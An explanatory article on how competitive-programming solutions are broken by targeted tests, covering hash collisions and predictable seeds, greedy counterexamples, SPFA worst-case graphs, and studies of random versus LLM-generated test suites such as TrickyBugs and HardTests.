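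C++'s uniform_int_distribution, which turns a generator's output into a number from a chosen range, can have the same weakness. If the range is 0 to 2^n − 1, common versions may just take the last n bits of the output. USACO Guide's *String Hashing* now recommends avoiding both such ranges and direct use of mt19937's output. However, its explanation of XOR hashing still gives one of these ranges, 0 to 2^63 − 1, as typical.

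Division by 3 stops the known attack, but nobody in the discussion proved that it restores the original bound of 1 in 2^64 for every input.

Specialists had long known about the flaw. Both mt19937 and its 64-bit version are Mersenne Twisters, which fail statistical tests designed to detect this kind of linearity. *It Is High Time We Let Go Of The Mersenne Twister* (Vigna, 2019) describes the usual reply, that most applications transform the numbers in ways that destroy the pattern. Schumacher, Nishimura and Matsumoto (2025), the last two of whom invented the generator, still hold in *Some Patterns of Duplications in the outputs of Mersenne Twister Pseudorandom* that failing such a test should not matter for most applications.

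XOR hashing is an exception because it combines the outputs with XOR, the operation under which they are linear. Vigna found that even ordinary integer calculations could go wrong. One experiment filled 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with random bits and counted the odd coefficients in their characteristic polynomials. A generator based on the AES cipher averaged 512.9, close to the expected half, but a small Mersenne Twister variant averaged 319.4. Vigna remarks that a statistical test becomes an attack once it uses too much knowledge about the generator. That is a fair objection to a statistical test, but a hacker on Codeforces is free to use such knowledge.

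### Three reasons for failing

Some programs submitted for problem 2014H also used random numbers with only 32 bits. One commenter argued that hackers could break them because, among a million 32-bit hashes, some pair is almost certain to collide. But such a program checks one XOR for each range instead of comparing every pair, so its probability of making a mistake on a test with 200,000 ranges is at most 200,000/2^32, or about 0.005%. On 100 such tests, the probability is about 0.5%. If a thousand contestants submitted this program, about five would fail without being hacked.

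One contestant blamed the 32-bit numbers for a successful hack. The commenter who had warned about collisions later read the generators for some of the hacks and found that they targeted predictable seeds instead, including time(0). A hacker could keep such a hack working for a few minutes by putting hundreds of cases in one test.

Programs that use random numbers can thus fail in three ways, which have different remedies:

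| | No guarantee to begin with | Guarantee lost through a predictable seed | Small probability of failure on each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | XOR hashing with direct outputs of mt19937_64 | The random-position method for 843B with seed 228 | XOR hashing for 2014H with good 32-bit random numbers |
| What breaks it | One input, whatever the seed | An input built for that seed | Any large test, very occasionally |
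| A second run on the same test | Fails again | Fails again, or passes if the seed was the time and has changed | Almost certainly passes |
| Remedy | Another generator or method | An unpredictable seed | More bits |

A string hash modulo 2^64 also belongs in the first column, even with a random base. A single run isn't enough to distinguish these cases, whether it determines a contest verdict or a test-based reward.

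### Is a predictable program wrong?

Um_nik thought that seed hacks had spoilt 843B, because a contestant could find the intended solution and implement it as the setters had, and the result would still depend on whether a hacker was in the same room. In Um_nik's view, the setters' own program was safer only because nobody could see it during the contest. "There is no bug in my solution, why should I be hacked?" Um_nik asked, and suggested disabling hacks on such problems or restricting them, for example to lists of at most 100 numbers.

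Some contestants complained that the hacks also contradicted an announcement, made during the round, that the list wouldn't depend on the program's queries. The list was fixed before the program ran, so in the narrow sense it didn't depend on them. But the hacker had arranged it around those queries, and a contestant could reasonably have taken the announcement to rule this out.

One of the setters replied that their program was better because it took its seed from a high-precision clock. By their standard, a program is correct only if it is impossible or nearly impossible to hack, so a program with a fixed seed is incorrect. They had considered Um_nik's restrictions beforehand and rejected them because fixed-seed programs would then have passed. They couldn't prepare tests against every possible seed, so they deliberately left that to hackers.

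The setters have the stronger case on correctness. The bound of 1.7 in a billion holds for every list only if the program draws its positions after the list has been chosen. A fixed seed determines the positions in advance, so some legal lists make the program fail every time. Um_nik's complaint about fairness is harder to answer. One contestant who had used a fixed seed felt they had survived only by luck, because no hacker was in their room.

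The argument returned in 2018, when V--o_o--V found an unusual defence against hacks. A few lines of code stopped the program from compiling between 18:50, shortly after its submission, and 20:15, when the contest would be over. The judge could compile and run the original submission, but could not test a hack against it. MikeMirzayanov found this creative, but said that it broke the rules and that he might count hacks on such programs as successful if people kept trying it.

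Another participant thought V--o_o--V had a point, because computer scientists accept randomized algorithms as valid and contestants shouldn't need to know how to hide a seed. The participant suggested that the judge could supply a random seed, change the clock time that programs read, or run a hacked program again later. Others replied that contestants write programs, not abstract algorithms, and already have to know about rounding errors and slow library routines. They added that a seed from the judge wouldn't help contestants who didn't use it.

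In the same discussion, a contestant who considered safe seeding trivial posted a template that took its seed from random_device, and somebody pointed out that this was predictable on Codeforces. The supporter of a judge-supplied seed took this as proof that even strong contestants make this mistake, and also argued that setters can design a problem so that rounding errors don't matter, but can't require a randomized solution without exposing contestants to seed hacks.

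The USA Computing Olympiad doesn't use anti-hash tests, so it avoids the dispute, but programs with fixed hash constants can still fail there. In the forum thread *Are there test cases in USACO designed to hack algorithms requiring arbitrary*, somebody reported that a program with base B = 2^31 − 1 and modulus M = 2^61 − 1 failed a test with only 25 strings of 50 letters in each group.

The cause was an accidental collision between the strings CGAA and AACA. With the codes A = 0, C = 1 and G = 2, their hashes differ by B³ + 2B² − B, which is B(B² + 2B − 1). For this base, the factor in brackets equals 2^62 − 2, exactly twice the modulus M, so the two hashes are equal modulo M. The base and the modulus were both one less than a power of two, though they had seemed arbitrary. If the base had been drawn at random from all the remainders modulo M, the probability that M divides the factor in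 brackets would have been only 2/M, or about one in 10^18.

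## Counterexamples to greedy rules and search shortcuts

A hacker can spot a fixed seed or a weak hash constant without understanding the rest of a program. Breaking a wrong algorithm takes more thought, because the hacker has to work out what the contestant assumed and build an input that violates that assumption.

Many of these mistakes are greedy rules. A greedy program builds its answer one choice at a time, always taking the option that looks best at the time and never revising an earlier choice.

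### Paying 6 with coins of 1, 3 and 4

Suppose the task is to find the fewest coins that add up to a given amount, with an unlimited supply of coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A greedy program keeps taking the largest coin that still fits. This works only if, for every amount, some optimal payment contains that coin, so the hacker looks for the smallest amount for which no optimal payment contains it.

For the amounts 1 to 5, the program uses 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 coins, the fewest possible in each case. For 6, it uses three coins (4, 1 and 1), but two are enough (3 and 3). Kozen and Zaks (1991) use the same example in *Optimal Bounds for the Change-Making Problem*.

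The greedy program fails on 6, 10, 14 and so on, and on no other amounts. Every amount has the form 4q + r, where r is the remainder on division by 4. If r is 2, the program uses q fours and two ones, for q + 2 coins. From 6 upward, these include at least one 4, and replacing 4 + 1 + 1 with 3 + 3 saves a coin. If r is 0 the program uses q coins, and if r is 1 or 3 it uses q + 1. No payment can use fewer in these cases, since no coin is worth more than 4.

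The input 6 breaks a program that follows the rule everywhere, but contestants often patch a rule they don't fully trust. One patch runs the greedy rule twice, with and without the 4 coin, and keeps the better result. That program pays 6 correctly but fails on 10, where both runs use four coins (4 + 4 + 1 + 1 and 3 + 3 + 3 + 1) and the optimum, 4 + 3 + 3, uses three. Another program might try every possibility for amounts up to 1,000 and use the greedy rule above that. The hacker then needs a large amount that leaves the same remainder as 6 when divided by 4, such as 999,999,998.

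If the coins are part of the input, the hacker can also make the mistake bigger. With coins of 1, k and k + 1, the greedy program pays 2k with one coin of k + 1 and k − 1 coins of 1. For k = 1,000, it uses 1,000 coins when two are enough. A large gap is useful in problems that accept answers close to the optimum.

### When the search can stop

The greedy rule for making change doesn't always give the fewest coins. It fails for old British coins, whose values in halfpennies included 1, 2, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 60. *Optimality of Greedy Change-Making* (Wagon, 2011) gives the example of 96, which the greedy rule pays with three coins (60 + 24 + 12) although two (48 + 48) are enough. The rule is tempting because it works for familiar money. *The change-making problem for six coin values and beyond* (2023) confirms that it always gives the fewest coins for US and EU coins.

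Coin systems for which the greedy rule is always optimal are rare. Course notes from Texas A&M cite a result by Thane Plambeck about systems with a 1-coin and two other coins drawn at random below N. The probability that the greedy rule is always optimal for such a system is about 8/(3√N), or roughly 8% for N = 1,000.

Testing small amounts one by one can find a counterexample to the greedy rule, but it can't prove that none exists without a limit on how far to search. Kozen and Zaks show that if a coin system has any counterexample, the smallest one is greater than the third-smallest coin plus 1 and less than the sum of the two largest coins. For coins of 1, 3 and 4, that leaves only 6 to check.

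The upper limit has a short proof. Let L be the largest coin, let x be at least the sum of the two largest coins, and suppose the greedy rule is optimal for every amount smaller than x. Pick any coin c from an optimal payment of x. If c is L, that payment already contains L. If c is smaller, then x − c is still at least L, so the greedy payment of x − c starts with L. That payment is optimal because x − c is less than x, so adding c gives an optimal payment of x that contains L. In both cases, some optimal payment of x contains L. The greedy rule also starts with L and pays the remaining x − L optimally, so it is optimal for x, and x can't be the smallest counterexample.

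Kozen and Zaks also avoid computing optimal payments. They look for an amount x and a coin c such that the greedy rule uses at least two more coins for x than for x − c. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the greedy rule uses three coins for 6 but one for 3, so adding a 3 to the payment for 3 pays 6 with only two coins. The smallest counterexample always meets this condition, but larger ones may not. With coins of 1, 4 and 5, the check finds 8 but misses 12, which the greedy rule also gets wrong.

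According to *greed can fail* (11011110, 2009), checking one amount is enough to tell whether the greedy rule always uses the fewest coins in a system of three coins. That amount is the smallest multiple of the middle coin that is at least as large as the largest coin. If the US had only coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents, it would be 30 cents. The greedy rule would pay it with six coins, a 25 and five ones, instead of three tens.

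Kozen and Zaks's range can still contain billions of amounts if the coins have large values. They asked whether a faster test existed, and David Pearson published one in 2005. *Canonical Coin Systems for Change-Making Problems* (2008) gives the theorem behind it, that the best payment of the smallest counterexample must have a particular form. Each candidate comes from paying C − 1 greedily for some coin C, choosing a smaller coin as a cut-off, removing all coins below it from the payment, and adding one more coin of the cut-off value.

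In the British system with C = 60, the greedy rule pays 59 as 48 + 6 + 2 + 2 + 1. A cut-off of 48 keeps only the 48, and adding another 48 gives 96, which is Wagon's counterexample. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, C = 4 and a cut-off of 3 give 3 + 3. Each pair of coins produces one candidate, and the test compares the number of coins in it with the number the greedy rule would use.

| Coins | Amounts in Chang and Gill's range (1970) | Amounts in Kozen and Zaks's range | Pearson's candidates |
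|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 24 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 6, 12, 24, 48, 60 | 13,974 | 100 | 21 |

*Combinatorics of the change-making problem* (2008) explains that m coins give about m²/2 candidate counterexamples, and that the work of checking them grows like m³. Seven coins would give 21 candidates even if they were worth up to a billion each.

Deciding whether the greedy rule is right for one given amount can be harder than deciding whether it is right for all amounts. Kozen and Zaks prove that the single-amount question is coNP-complete when the numbers are large, so no known algorithm always answers it quickly. A hacker doesn't have to answer it, since any amount where the rule fails works as a counterexample.

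### Enumerating tiny cases

Most contest problems have no theorem like this. Contestants instead stress-test the greedy program against a slow, exhaustive one on every tiny input.

Suppose the task is to choose as many jobs as possible from a list, where each job has a start and an end and no two chosen jobs may overlap, though one may start when another ends. One natural rule is to take the shortest job first. With whole-number times from 0 to 6 there are 21 possible jobs, which form 1,771 different lists of three, ignoring order and allowing repeats. A computer can check all of them almost instantly and find that the rule fails on the jobs 0–3, 3–6 and 2–4, because taking 2–4 first rules out the other two.

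The same search breaks the rule that takes the earliest start, because the job 0–6 rules out 1–2 and 3–4. But it finds nothing against a third rule, which takes the job that overlaps with the fewest others. This rule is right for every list of three jobs and still wrong in general. One counterexample has 11 jobs:

- 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8, which together are the best choice
- 3–5
- three copies of 1–3 and three copies of 5–7

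The job 3–5 overlaps two others, and every other job overlaps at least three, so the rule takes 3–5 first. It can then take only one more job on each side, for a total of three. There are about 13 billion lists of 11 jobs with times from 0 to 8, so checking them all would take far longer. A hacker who understands the rule can instead build the example directly, by adding a job that overlaps the two middle jobs of the best selection, then adding duplicate jobs elsewhere until that job has the fewest overlaps.

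| Rule | 0–3, 3–6, 2–4 (best: 2) | 0–6, 1–2, 3–4 (best: 2) | The 11 jobs (best: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest job first | 1 | 2 | Depends on how it breaks ties |
| Earliest start first | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Fewest overlaps first | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Earliest end first | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Only the last rule is correct. In any optimal schedule, one can replace the first job with the job that ends earliest without causing an overlap. This argument covers lists of every length, which enumeration cannot do.

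### Shortest paths through a queue

Some shortcuts always give the right answer but are fast only on typical inputs. The best-known ones are used to find the shortest paths from one node of a network to all the others.

In each round, the Bellman-Ford algorithm checks whether each edge gives a shorter path to the node at its end, and updates that node's distance if it does. If no cycle has negative total length, a shortest path in a network of V nodes has at most V − 1 edges, so V − 1 rounds are enough. With E edges, the running time is O(VE). For 100,000 nodes and 200,000 edges, this is about 20 billion steps.

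A common shortcut in the Bellman-Ford algorithm is to stop as soon as a round changes no distances. Shortest paths in a random network typically have at most a few dozen edges, so the program soon stops. VisuAlgo, a site that animates algorithms, has an example called "Bellman-Ford's Killer", a chain of seven nodes whose six edges are listed in the worst possible order. If the edges were listed in order from the start of the chain, one round would find all the distances and another would confirm them, for 12 edge checks. In reverse order, each round corrects only one more node, so the program needs all 36 checks.

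StrongerInChaos used early exit on a problem from CSES, a collection of practice problems, and ran out of time on six tests. The program was accepted after StrongerInChaos sorted the edges into a better order and removed duplicates. Reversing the list of edges has no effect on a program that sorts them, so anyone trying to break this one would have to study its sorting order.

The Shortest Path Faster Algorithm (SPFA), a more ambitious shortcut, keeps a queue of nodes whose distances have recently improved and checks only the edges that leave them. A node goes back into the queue if its distance improves again. 姜 (2009), in *迭代求解的利器*, a Chinese olympiad paper, praised SPFA as efficient and simple. Chow (2026), in *Graph (II)*, slides for training Hong Kong's olympiad team, puts the average work on random graphs at about E steps, but gives the worst case as O(VE), the same as for Bellman-Ford.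 The average is an observation that has not been proved. kpw29, who had seen an estimate of E log V, asked on Codeforces whether any paper had analysed it, and the replies offered only grid-like graphs as bad cases.

To slow SPFA, a hacker makes a node with many outgoing edges re-enter the queue again and again. In December 2024, wery0 offered a contest T-shirt to the first person to hack an SPFA program that shuffled its edges before starting. Somebody soon won it. One of the graphs posted in the comments has a chain of k nodes, numbered from 0, and a hub with edges to k other nodes. Each step along the chain has length 1, and chain node i has an edge to the hub of length N − 2i, where N is a little over 2k. The route to the hub through node i therefore has length

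i + (N − 2i) = N − i.

Each chain node offers a route that is shorter by 1 than the last. The program keeps finding a better distance for the hub, and each time it has to check all k of the hub's edges again. The posted graph had k = 33,332, which makes about 1.1 billion checks. Shuffling the edges can at best let the program handle the hub after every second chain node instead of every one, which halves the work. (The commenter also added nodes to defeat another trick, which moved some nodes forward in the queue.)

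Another commenter broke the same program with a different graph, which also has a chain of edges of length 1 but gives each node five long edges that skip ahead. The program reaches most nodes by the long edges first, then has to correct their distances when it finds the shorter paths along the chain. The commenter chose five by trying different values.

Contestants have proposed many refinements of SPFA, such as putting a node at the front of the queue if its distance is small. Chow warns that the worst case is still O(VE) with this refinement, and with another that postpones nodes with large distances. On Codeforces, hyman00 shared two graphs that made one contestant's SPFA program run for up to 5 seconds, and a commenter hoped somebody would add them to the problem's tests.

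In China, such tests gave rise to the saying that SPFA is dead. Farkas_W repeats it in *题解 SP50 【INCARDS* but writes that the algorithm is still worth using. A popular but unconfirmed story traces the saying to the national olympiad NOI 2018, where the setters supposedly included graphs built against SPFA.

The usual alternative is Dijkstra's algorithm, which always handles the nearest unfinished node next. If no edge has a negative length, it handles each node's edges only once, including the hub's. A task at the 2013 Asia-Pacific Informatics Olympiad asked contestants to break this assumption and others by submitting inputs instead of programs. USACO Guide's *Part 1* explains how to slow the task's Dijkstra program with a chain of triangles that contain negative edges. The program first takes the longer way round each triangle, then finds the shorter way and repeats all the work beyond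 it, so sixteen triangles multiply the work by 2^16, or 65,536. Chow shows that a version that never returns to a finished node, which differs by only a line or two of code, gives wrong distances instead, such as 24 for a node whose true distance is 10.

### Searches that usually stop early

A search program can also be fast only because most inputs have many solutions. Suppose the task is to decide whether some of 40 numbers add up to a target. A program tries subsets one after another, abandons any whose sum gets too large, and stops at the first success. If the numbers are random and at most a million, and the target is about half their total, around 240,000 of the trillion or so subsets add up to the target, so the program will probably find one after a few million attempts.

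If all the numbers are even and the target is odd, no subset adds up to the target, and the program has to try about half of the subsets, over 500 billion. A contestant may have thought of this and added a check for odd and even numbers. The hacker can then use multiples of 3 with a target that isn't a multiple of 3.

Knowing a bad case from a textbook isn't always enough. A maximum-flow program finds how much can pass from a source to a sink through links of limited capacity. The Ford-Fulkerson method repeatedly finds a path with spare capacity and sends as much as it can along it. In the standard bad example, the source connects to nodes A and B, both connect to the sink, and each of these four links has a capacity of a billion. A fifth link, from A to B, has a capacity of 1. If the search always uses this link, alternating between forwards and backwards, every path carries 1 unit and the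 program needs two billion rounds.

JasonMendoza2008 pointed out that this fails against a program that tries each node's links in a fixed order. Such a program may start with the path through the small link, but this fills the link. The next path then goes from A straight to the sink and carries almost a billion units, so the program finishes after about four rounds. JasonMendoza2008 also reported trying billions of generated inputs to slow their own program, without finding a bad case. They had heard of a generator that could produce one, but its documentation was in Japanese.

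### Wrong solutions written on purpose

Since a test against one mistake often misses another, setters write several wrong solutions themselves and check that the suite rejects each of them. For a shortest-path problem with up to 100,000 nodes and edge lengths up to 10^9, the list might begin like this:

| Wrong solution | What it relies on | Test that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford with early exit | Shortest paths have few edges | A long chain with its edges in reverse order |
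| SPFA | A node's distance rarely improves more than a few times | The chain and hub |
| Dijkstra without a check for outdated entries | The queue contains few outdated entries | The chain and hub |
| Dijkstra with 10^12 as "infinity" | No distance exceeds 10^12 | A chain of 100,000 nodes with every edge of length 10^9 |

The third program makes a common mistake in Dijkstra's algorithm. When the algorithm finds a shorter way to a node, most programs add a new entry to the queue and skip the old one later. This program doesn't skip the old entry, so it checks the node's edges again. In the chain-and-hub graph, every chain node adds an entry for the hub, so the test built against SPFA also breaks this program.

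The reversed chain, however, does not slow SPFA, because each of its nodes enters the queue only once. The chain-and-hub graph does not slow Bellman-Ford with early exit if the chain's edges come in order. In that case, the first round settles the whole chain, the second corrects the hub and its neighbours, and the third changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. Neither test uses distances near 10^12. A suite with only one of these graphs would accept at least one of the four programs.

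A test can contain the right graph and still miss a bug because of the order in which it lists the edges. Anthony_Smith hacked a program for a CSES problem that asks for the longest path through a network, or −1 if paths can be arbitrarily long. The program followed each node's edges in reverse input order, and its answer depended on that order. It passed test 27, but when Anthony_Smith swapped only the first two edges of that test, it printed 3 instead of −1. A setter can guard against this by including the same graph several times, with its edges in forward, reversed and shuffled order.

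## What targeted tests catch that random tests miss

A setter can generate a thousand random inputs in less time than it takes to design one chain-and-hub graph, so the graph is worth designing only if it exposes a mistake that those inputs would miss.

### How many random tests a wrong program survives

The failure rate q of a wrong program is the probability that one random test from a given generator makes it fail. If the tests are independent, the program passes all n tests with probability (1 − q)^n. For small q this is close to e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when qn reaches about 3. Catching the program with 95% probability therefore takes about 3/q tests.

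The greedy rule for making change with coins of 1, 3 and 4 fails on about a quarter of all amounts, so ten random tests catch it with probability 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%. Random tests almost never catch a string hash modulo 2^64. Even if each test made the program compare 5 billion pairs of random strings, a judge running one test per second would need about 350 years to have a 95% chance of catching it. A single test built from a Thue-Morse string is enough to make the hash fail.

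| Wrong program | Failure rate per random test | Random tests for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule for coins of 1, 3 and 4 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 32-bit keys in the counting problem | 1 in 2,150 | 6,400 |
| String hash modulo 2^64, with 5 billion comparisons per test | 1 in 3.7 billion | 11 billion |

Packing many cases into one file reduces the number of files random testing needs, since each independent case counts as a test in the formula. If the counting problem allowed 1,000 lists per file, seven files would be enough to catch the 32-bit keys. No similar method makes random testing practical for the case in the last row.

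By the same formula, a program that has passed 100 random tests probably fails on fewer than 3% of the generator's inputs. That is reassuring if later inputs will come from the same generator, but a hacker needs only one input that breaks the program, however rare.

### The failure rate depends on the generator

The same program can have a failure rate near zero with one test generator and near 100% with another. He et al. give an example in which the input is two numbers, n and m, with n ≤ m ≤ N = 500 million. The program must print the smallest number of multiplications by 2 or 3 that turn n into m, or −1 if this is impossible.

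Suppose a generator picks evenly from all legal pairs. The values reachable from n are n, 2n, 3n, 4n, 6n and so on. Over all n, the number of pairs with an answer is about

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 3N,

out of roughly N²/2 legal pairs. The share is 6/N, or about 1 in 83 million. A program that always prints −1 would therefore survive any realistic number of random tests, and it would take about 250 million of them to catch it with 95% probability.

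He and colleagues avoid this by asking a language model to list the kinds of answer a problem can have and write a separate generator for each. In their example, one generator makes m by starting from a random n and multiplying it by 2 or 3 up to 20 times. As printed, it stops only after m has passed the limit, so by a rough count only one pair in eight is legal. The validator printed with it checks only the range of n, so it wouldn't discard the illegal pairs. Another generator makes impossible pairs by increasing m until it is no longer a multiple of n.

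These two generators still miss some mistakes. For example, a program might print −1 if m isn't a multiple of n, and otherwise divide m by n and count the factors of 2 and 3 in the result, without checking for other prime factors. For n = 1 and m = 10, it prints 1 instead of −1. Neither generator produces a case like this, because m is never a multiple of n in the impossible pairs, and m / n has no prime factors other than 2 and 3 in the possible ones.

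A third generator in the example takes n from 1 to 5 and m from 400 to 500 million. The language model wrote it to slow down programs that try every sequence of multiplications. It probably wouldn't slow them enough, since such a search makes at most about 20 million calls, which take a C++ program a fraction of a second. But m is a multiple of n in 46% of these pairs, and the quotient nearly always has other factors, so the test accidentally catches the program that doesn't check for them.

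| Wrong program | Any legal pair | Pairs built to be possible | Pairs built to be impossible | Small n, large m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints −1 | 1 in 83 million | 100% | 0% | Almost 0% |
| Ignores leftover factors | About 1 in 15 million | 0% | 0% | 46% |

### Random tests on programs that a judge had accepted

Random tests have found many mistakes that a jury's own tests missed. In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) studied 541,552 programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted for 939 problems. Using randomly generated tests, they found 3,440 wrong programs, about 0.6% of the total, spread over 43.4% of the problems (Hort and Moonen quote 43.1%). With 577 accepted programs per problem on average, even a low error rate leaves at least one wrong program for many problems.

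In *TrickyBugs*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) published a cleaned set of 3,043 wrong programs from 324 of the problems and described the method. For each problem, they wrote a generator by hand that drew each value uniformly at random from its legal range, and used it to make 100 inputs. They dropped 48 problems that had several right answers. For the rest, they ran all the accepted programs on each input and took the most common output as correct. These random inputs exposed mistakes that AtCoder's own tests, which averaged 28 per problem, had missed.

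AtCoder's test suites looked good by the usual measures. The original tests executed every line of code in 88.2% of the wrong programs. For 32.5%, they also had a perfect mutation score, which means they detected every small change that the researchers made to the program. Neither measure guarantees that the tests include an input that makes the wrong program fail.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*, describe a program that has to decide whether three integers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order, but checks only whether they add up to 17. One input can execute all of its code. If the integers run from 1 to 10, 72 of the 1,000 inputs expose the bug, and a hundred random tests will almost certainly include one. If they ran from 1 to 100, only 117 inputs in a million would, and a hundred random tests would catch the bug about 1% of the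 time.

The number of wrong programs that the TrickyBugs tests found levelled off at around 95 inputs per problem, and the number of problems with at least one wrong program levelled off at around 15 inputs. TrickyBugs concluded that 100 inputs were generally enough for its method. The qualification "for its method" is right, because 100 tests catch 95% of programs with a failure rate of 3% but only 1% of those with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. These counts would level off in the same way whether the accepted programs contained ten such rare mistakes or ten thousand. The tests would also miss a mistake that most contestants shared, because the wrong output would win the vote and be taken as correct.

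TrickyBugs can't show whether targeted tests are needed, because it contains only mistakes that random tests had found. The first release of *TrickyBugs* (2023) calls the random inputs "hack test inputs", which can mislead readers because no contestant wrote them to break anything.

The same selection affects later work with these data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used 366 of the programs to evaluate tests made with a language model. When they asked ChatGPT for complete tests, only 6.3% of the tests that a program failed revealed a real mistake, mostly because the expected outputs were wrong. Their own system, AID, asks the model for a random generator and for several repaired copies of the program, then looks for inputs on which the copies and the original disagree. It reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 41% on C++ programs and 42% on Python programs. The best earlier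 method had 25% and 35%. But AID's inputs were random again, which suits a dataset collected with random inputs, and the study left time-outs out of its scope. (Liu (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, calls the system TrickCatcher. *Tricky²* (2026) has since used TrickyBugs for a benchmark on how human and model-made errors interact.)

### Four kinds of input in HardTests

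He and colleagues set out to catch slow programs as well as wrong ones. Their dataset, HardTests, has about 26,600 problems from 13 contest sites, with 39 tests per problem on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the inputs or the generators, at a cost of about 23 cents per problem. There are four kinds of input:

- LLMGen: ten small inputs that the model writes directly, imitating the samples in the statement
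- RPGen: one random generator that respects the constraints, run 20 times
- SPGen: one generator for each kind of answer, run ten times each, which replaces RPGen on problems with several kinds
- HackGen: one generator for each way in which a flawed program might fail, run ten times each

HackGen prompts the model to describe several flawed programs, work out when each would fail or run out of time, and write a generator for each case, skipping any case where the input would merely be large. These tests are targeted in that they are aimed at known wrong approaches, but the prompt includes only a correct solution, not a contestant's faulty program.

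One of the prompt's examples shows that a test can slow down one naive program but not another. The task is to delete pairs of equal neighbouring letters from a string of up to 100,000 letters until no such pairs are left. A naive program scans the string repeatedly. A string such as aabbcc slows it down if it deletes one pair per scan, but not if it deletes every pair it finds. The prompt gives a mirrored string such as abccba as a test for theצsecond version, because only the middle pair can be deleted in each scan. At full length, the scans cover about 2.5 billion letters in total.

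Two AtCoder problems show the limits of random inputs. In one, the program must add up the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A program written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B computed every product separately. It passed the small inputs, but a typical random list has 100,000 numbers, which make 5 billion pairs, so RPGen caught it easily.

The other problem gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row and asks for the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. A program written by the 14B version of the same model simulated the walk from every square. With random heights, a walk lasts less than one step on average, so the program is fast. A billion steps would require a downhill stretch of about 45,000 squares, and a random list will almost never contain a stretch of even 15. HackGen produced a strictly decreasing list, on which the program needs 5 billion steps.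 It also produced an increasing list and an alternating one, neither of which slows this program.

Some of the worst cases HackGen finds are harmless. For Euclid's method of computing greatest common divisors, it used consecutive Fibonacci numbers, which make the method take as many steps as possible, but that is still fewer than 90 steps for numbers below 10^18.

### What the hacking inputs add

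To evaluate the tests, He and colleagues collected ten programs from each of three language models for 1,253 problems, and ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. They compared the results with AtCoder's official tests and with verdicts from Codeforces. The next table gives precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) and recall (also called the true positive rate) for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

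| Difficulty | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests without HackGen | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% / 80% | 93% / 93% | 95% / 98% | 95% / 98% |
| 2 | 76% / 81% | 64% / 86% | 53% / 99% | 95% / 98% |
| 3 | 54% / 65% | 39% / 66% | 63% / 75% | 71% / 75% |
| 4 and above | 18% / 90% | 11% / 100% | 48% / 95% | 56% / 95% |

The gap is much smaller on programs written by people. TACO's tests had slightly higher average precision on these than HardTests, 81.5% against 79.1%, but rejected 19% of the correct programs, compared with 7% for HardTests. Slow programs explain part of the difference between human and model submissions. Among wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by language models failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by people.

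Since only HackGen separates the last two columns, they show what the hacking inputs contribute. Averaged over the four levels of difficulty, precision rose as follows when He and colleagues added each kind of input:

| Programs written by | LLMGen only | With RPGen or SPGen | With HackGen as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.4% | 64.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.1% | 73.2% | 81.5% |
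| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| People | 62.7% | 76.8% | 79.1% |

The random and stratified generators contributed more than HackGen in every row. HackGen added 14.5 points for the weakest model, but only about two for GPT-4o and for people. It lowered average recall by less than one point.

Its gains are also uneven. On AtCoder problems, HackGen raised average precision by 1 to 4 points, depending on the model. On Codeforces, it added 18 points for the 7B model, mostly at difficulty 2, where precision rose from 41% to 93%. At the same difficulty, the 14B model's precision rose from 58% to 88%, but GPT-4o's hardly rose. This pattern could come from a few problems on which the two Qwen models made the same mistake, so the 14.5 points may not carry over to another set of problems.

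These gains also may not come from targeting alone, because adding HackGen adds tests, and He and colleagues didn't try adding the same number of random tests instead. The number of tests affects precision. When they deleted 60% of the HardTests tests at random, precision on 500 AtCoder problems fell by 5.9 points. (AtCoder's official suites lost only 0.6 points, so many of their tests are redundant.) More random tests would not have helped with a case like the decreasing list, but another twenty would have caught a mistake with a 5% failure rate about 64% of the time.

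Demanding tests can also reject good programs. On a Codeforces problem about paths in a tree, HardTests rejected three slow programs and the one correct program, which exceeded the time limit on the researchers' machines. SymPrompt, which has a language model write tests to cover every path through the code, used trees of at most eight nodes for that problem, and all four programs passed. Across 163 programs by GPT-4o, SymPrompt's tests caused no time-outs, while HardTests caught all 36 slow programs.

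### When a better generator is enough

An experienced setter might argue that most targeted tests make up for bad generators. A good generator would produce tiny and huge cases, repeated values, sorted and reversed lists, chains and stars, and every kind of answer. The figures above support much of this, since general-purpose generators accounted for most of the gain.

If a generator chooses among ten shapes at random and one of them breaks a program, the failure rate q is at least about 1 in 10, and by the formula 30 tests are enough. If the program fails only when three independent features occur together, each with a 1 in 10 chance, q is 1 in 1,000 and the generator needs 3,000 tests. SPFA's chain-and-hub graph needs a long chain, a hub with many neighbours and edge lengths that fall by exactly the right amount. A generator won't combine these unless its author already has SPFA in mind,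 which makes the test a targeted one.

Mistakes that show up on small inputs can be caught without targeted tests. One HackGen example asks whether a number w from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. Programs that print "yes" for every even w fail only on 2. Twenty random values would catch them 18% of the time, but a suite can include all 100 values. Random tests can also catch greedy rules that fail on a few small jobs or coins, provided the generator produces many tiny cases.

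| Mistake | Would a well-structured generator catch it? |
|---|---|
| Greedy rule that fails on small inputs | Yes, with enough tiny cases |
| Wrong handling of a rare kind of answer | Usually, with a generator for each kind |
| Slow method exposed by a sorted list or a chain | Yes, if its author included that shape |
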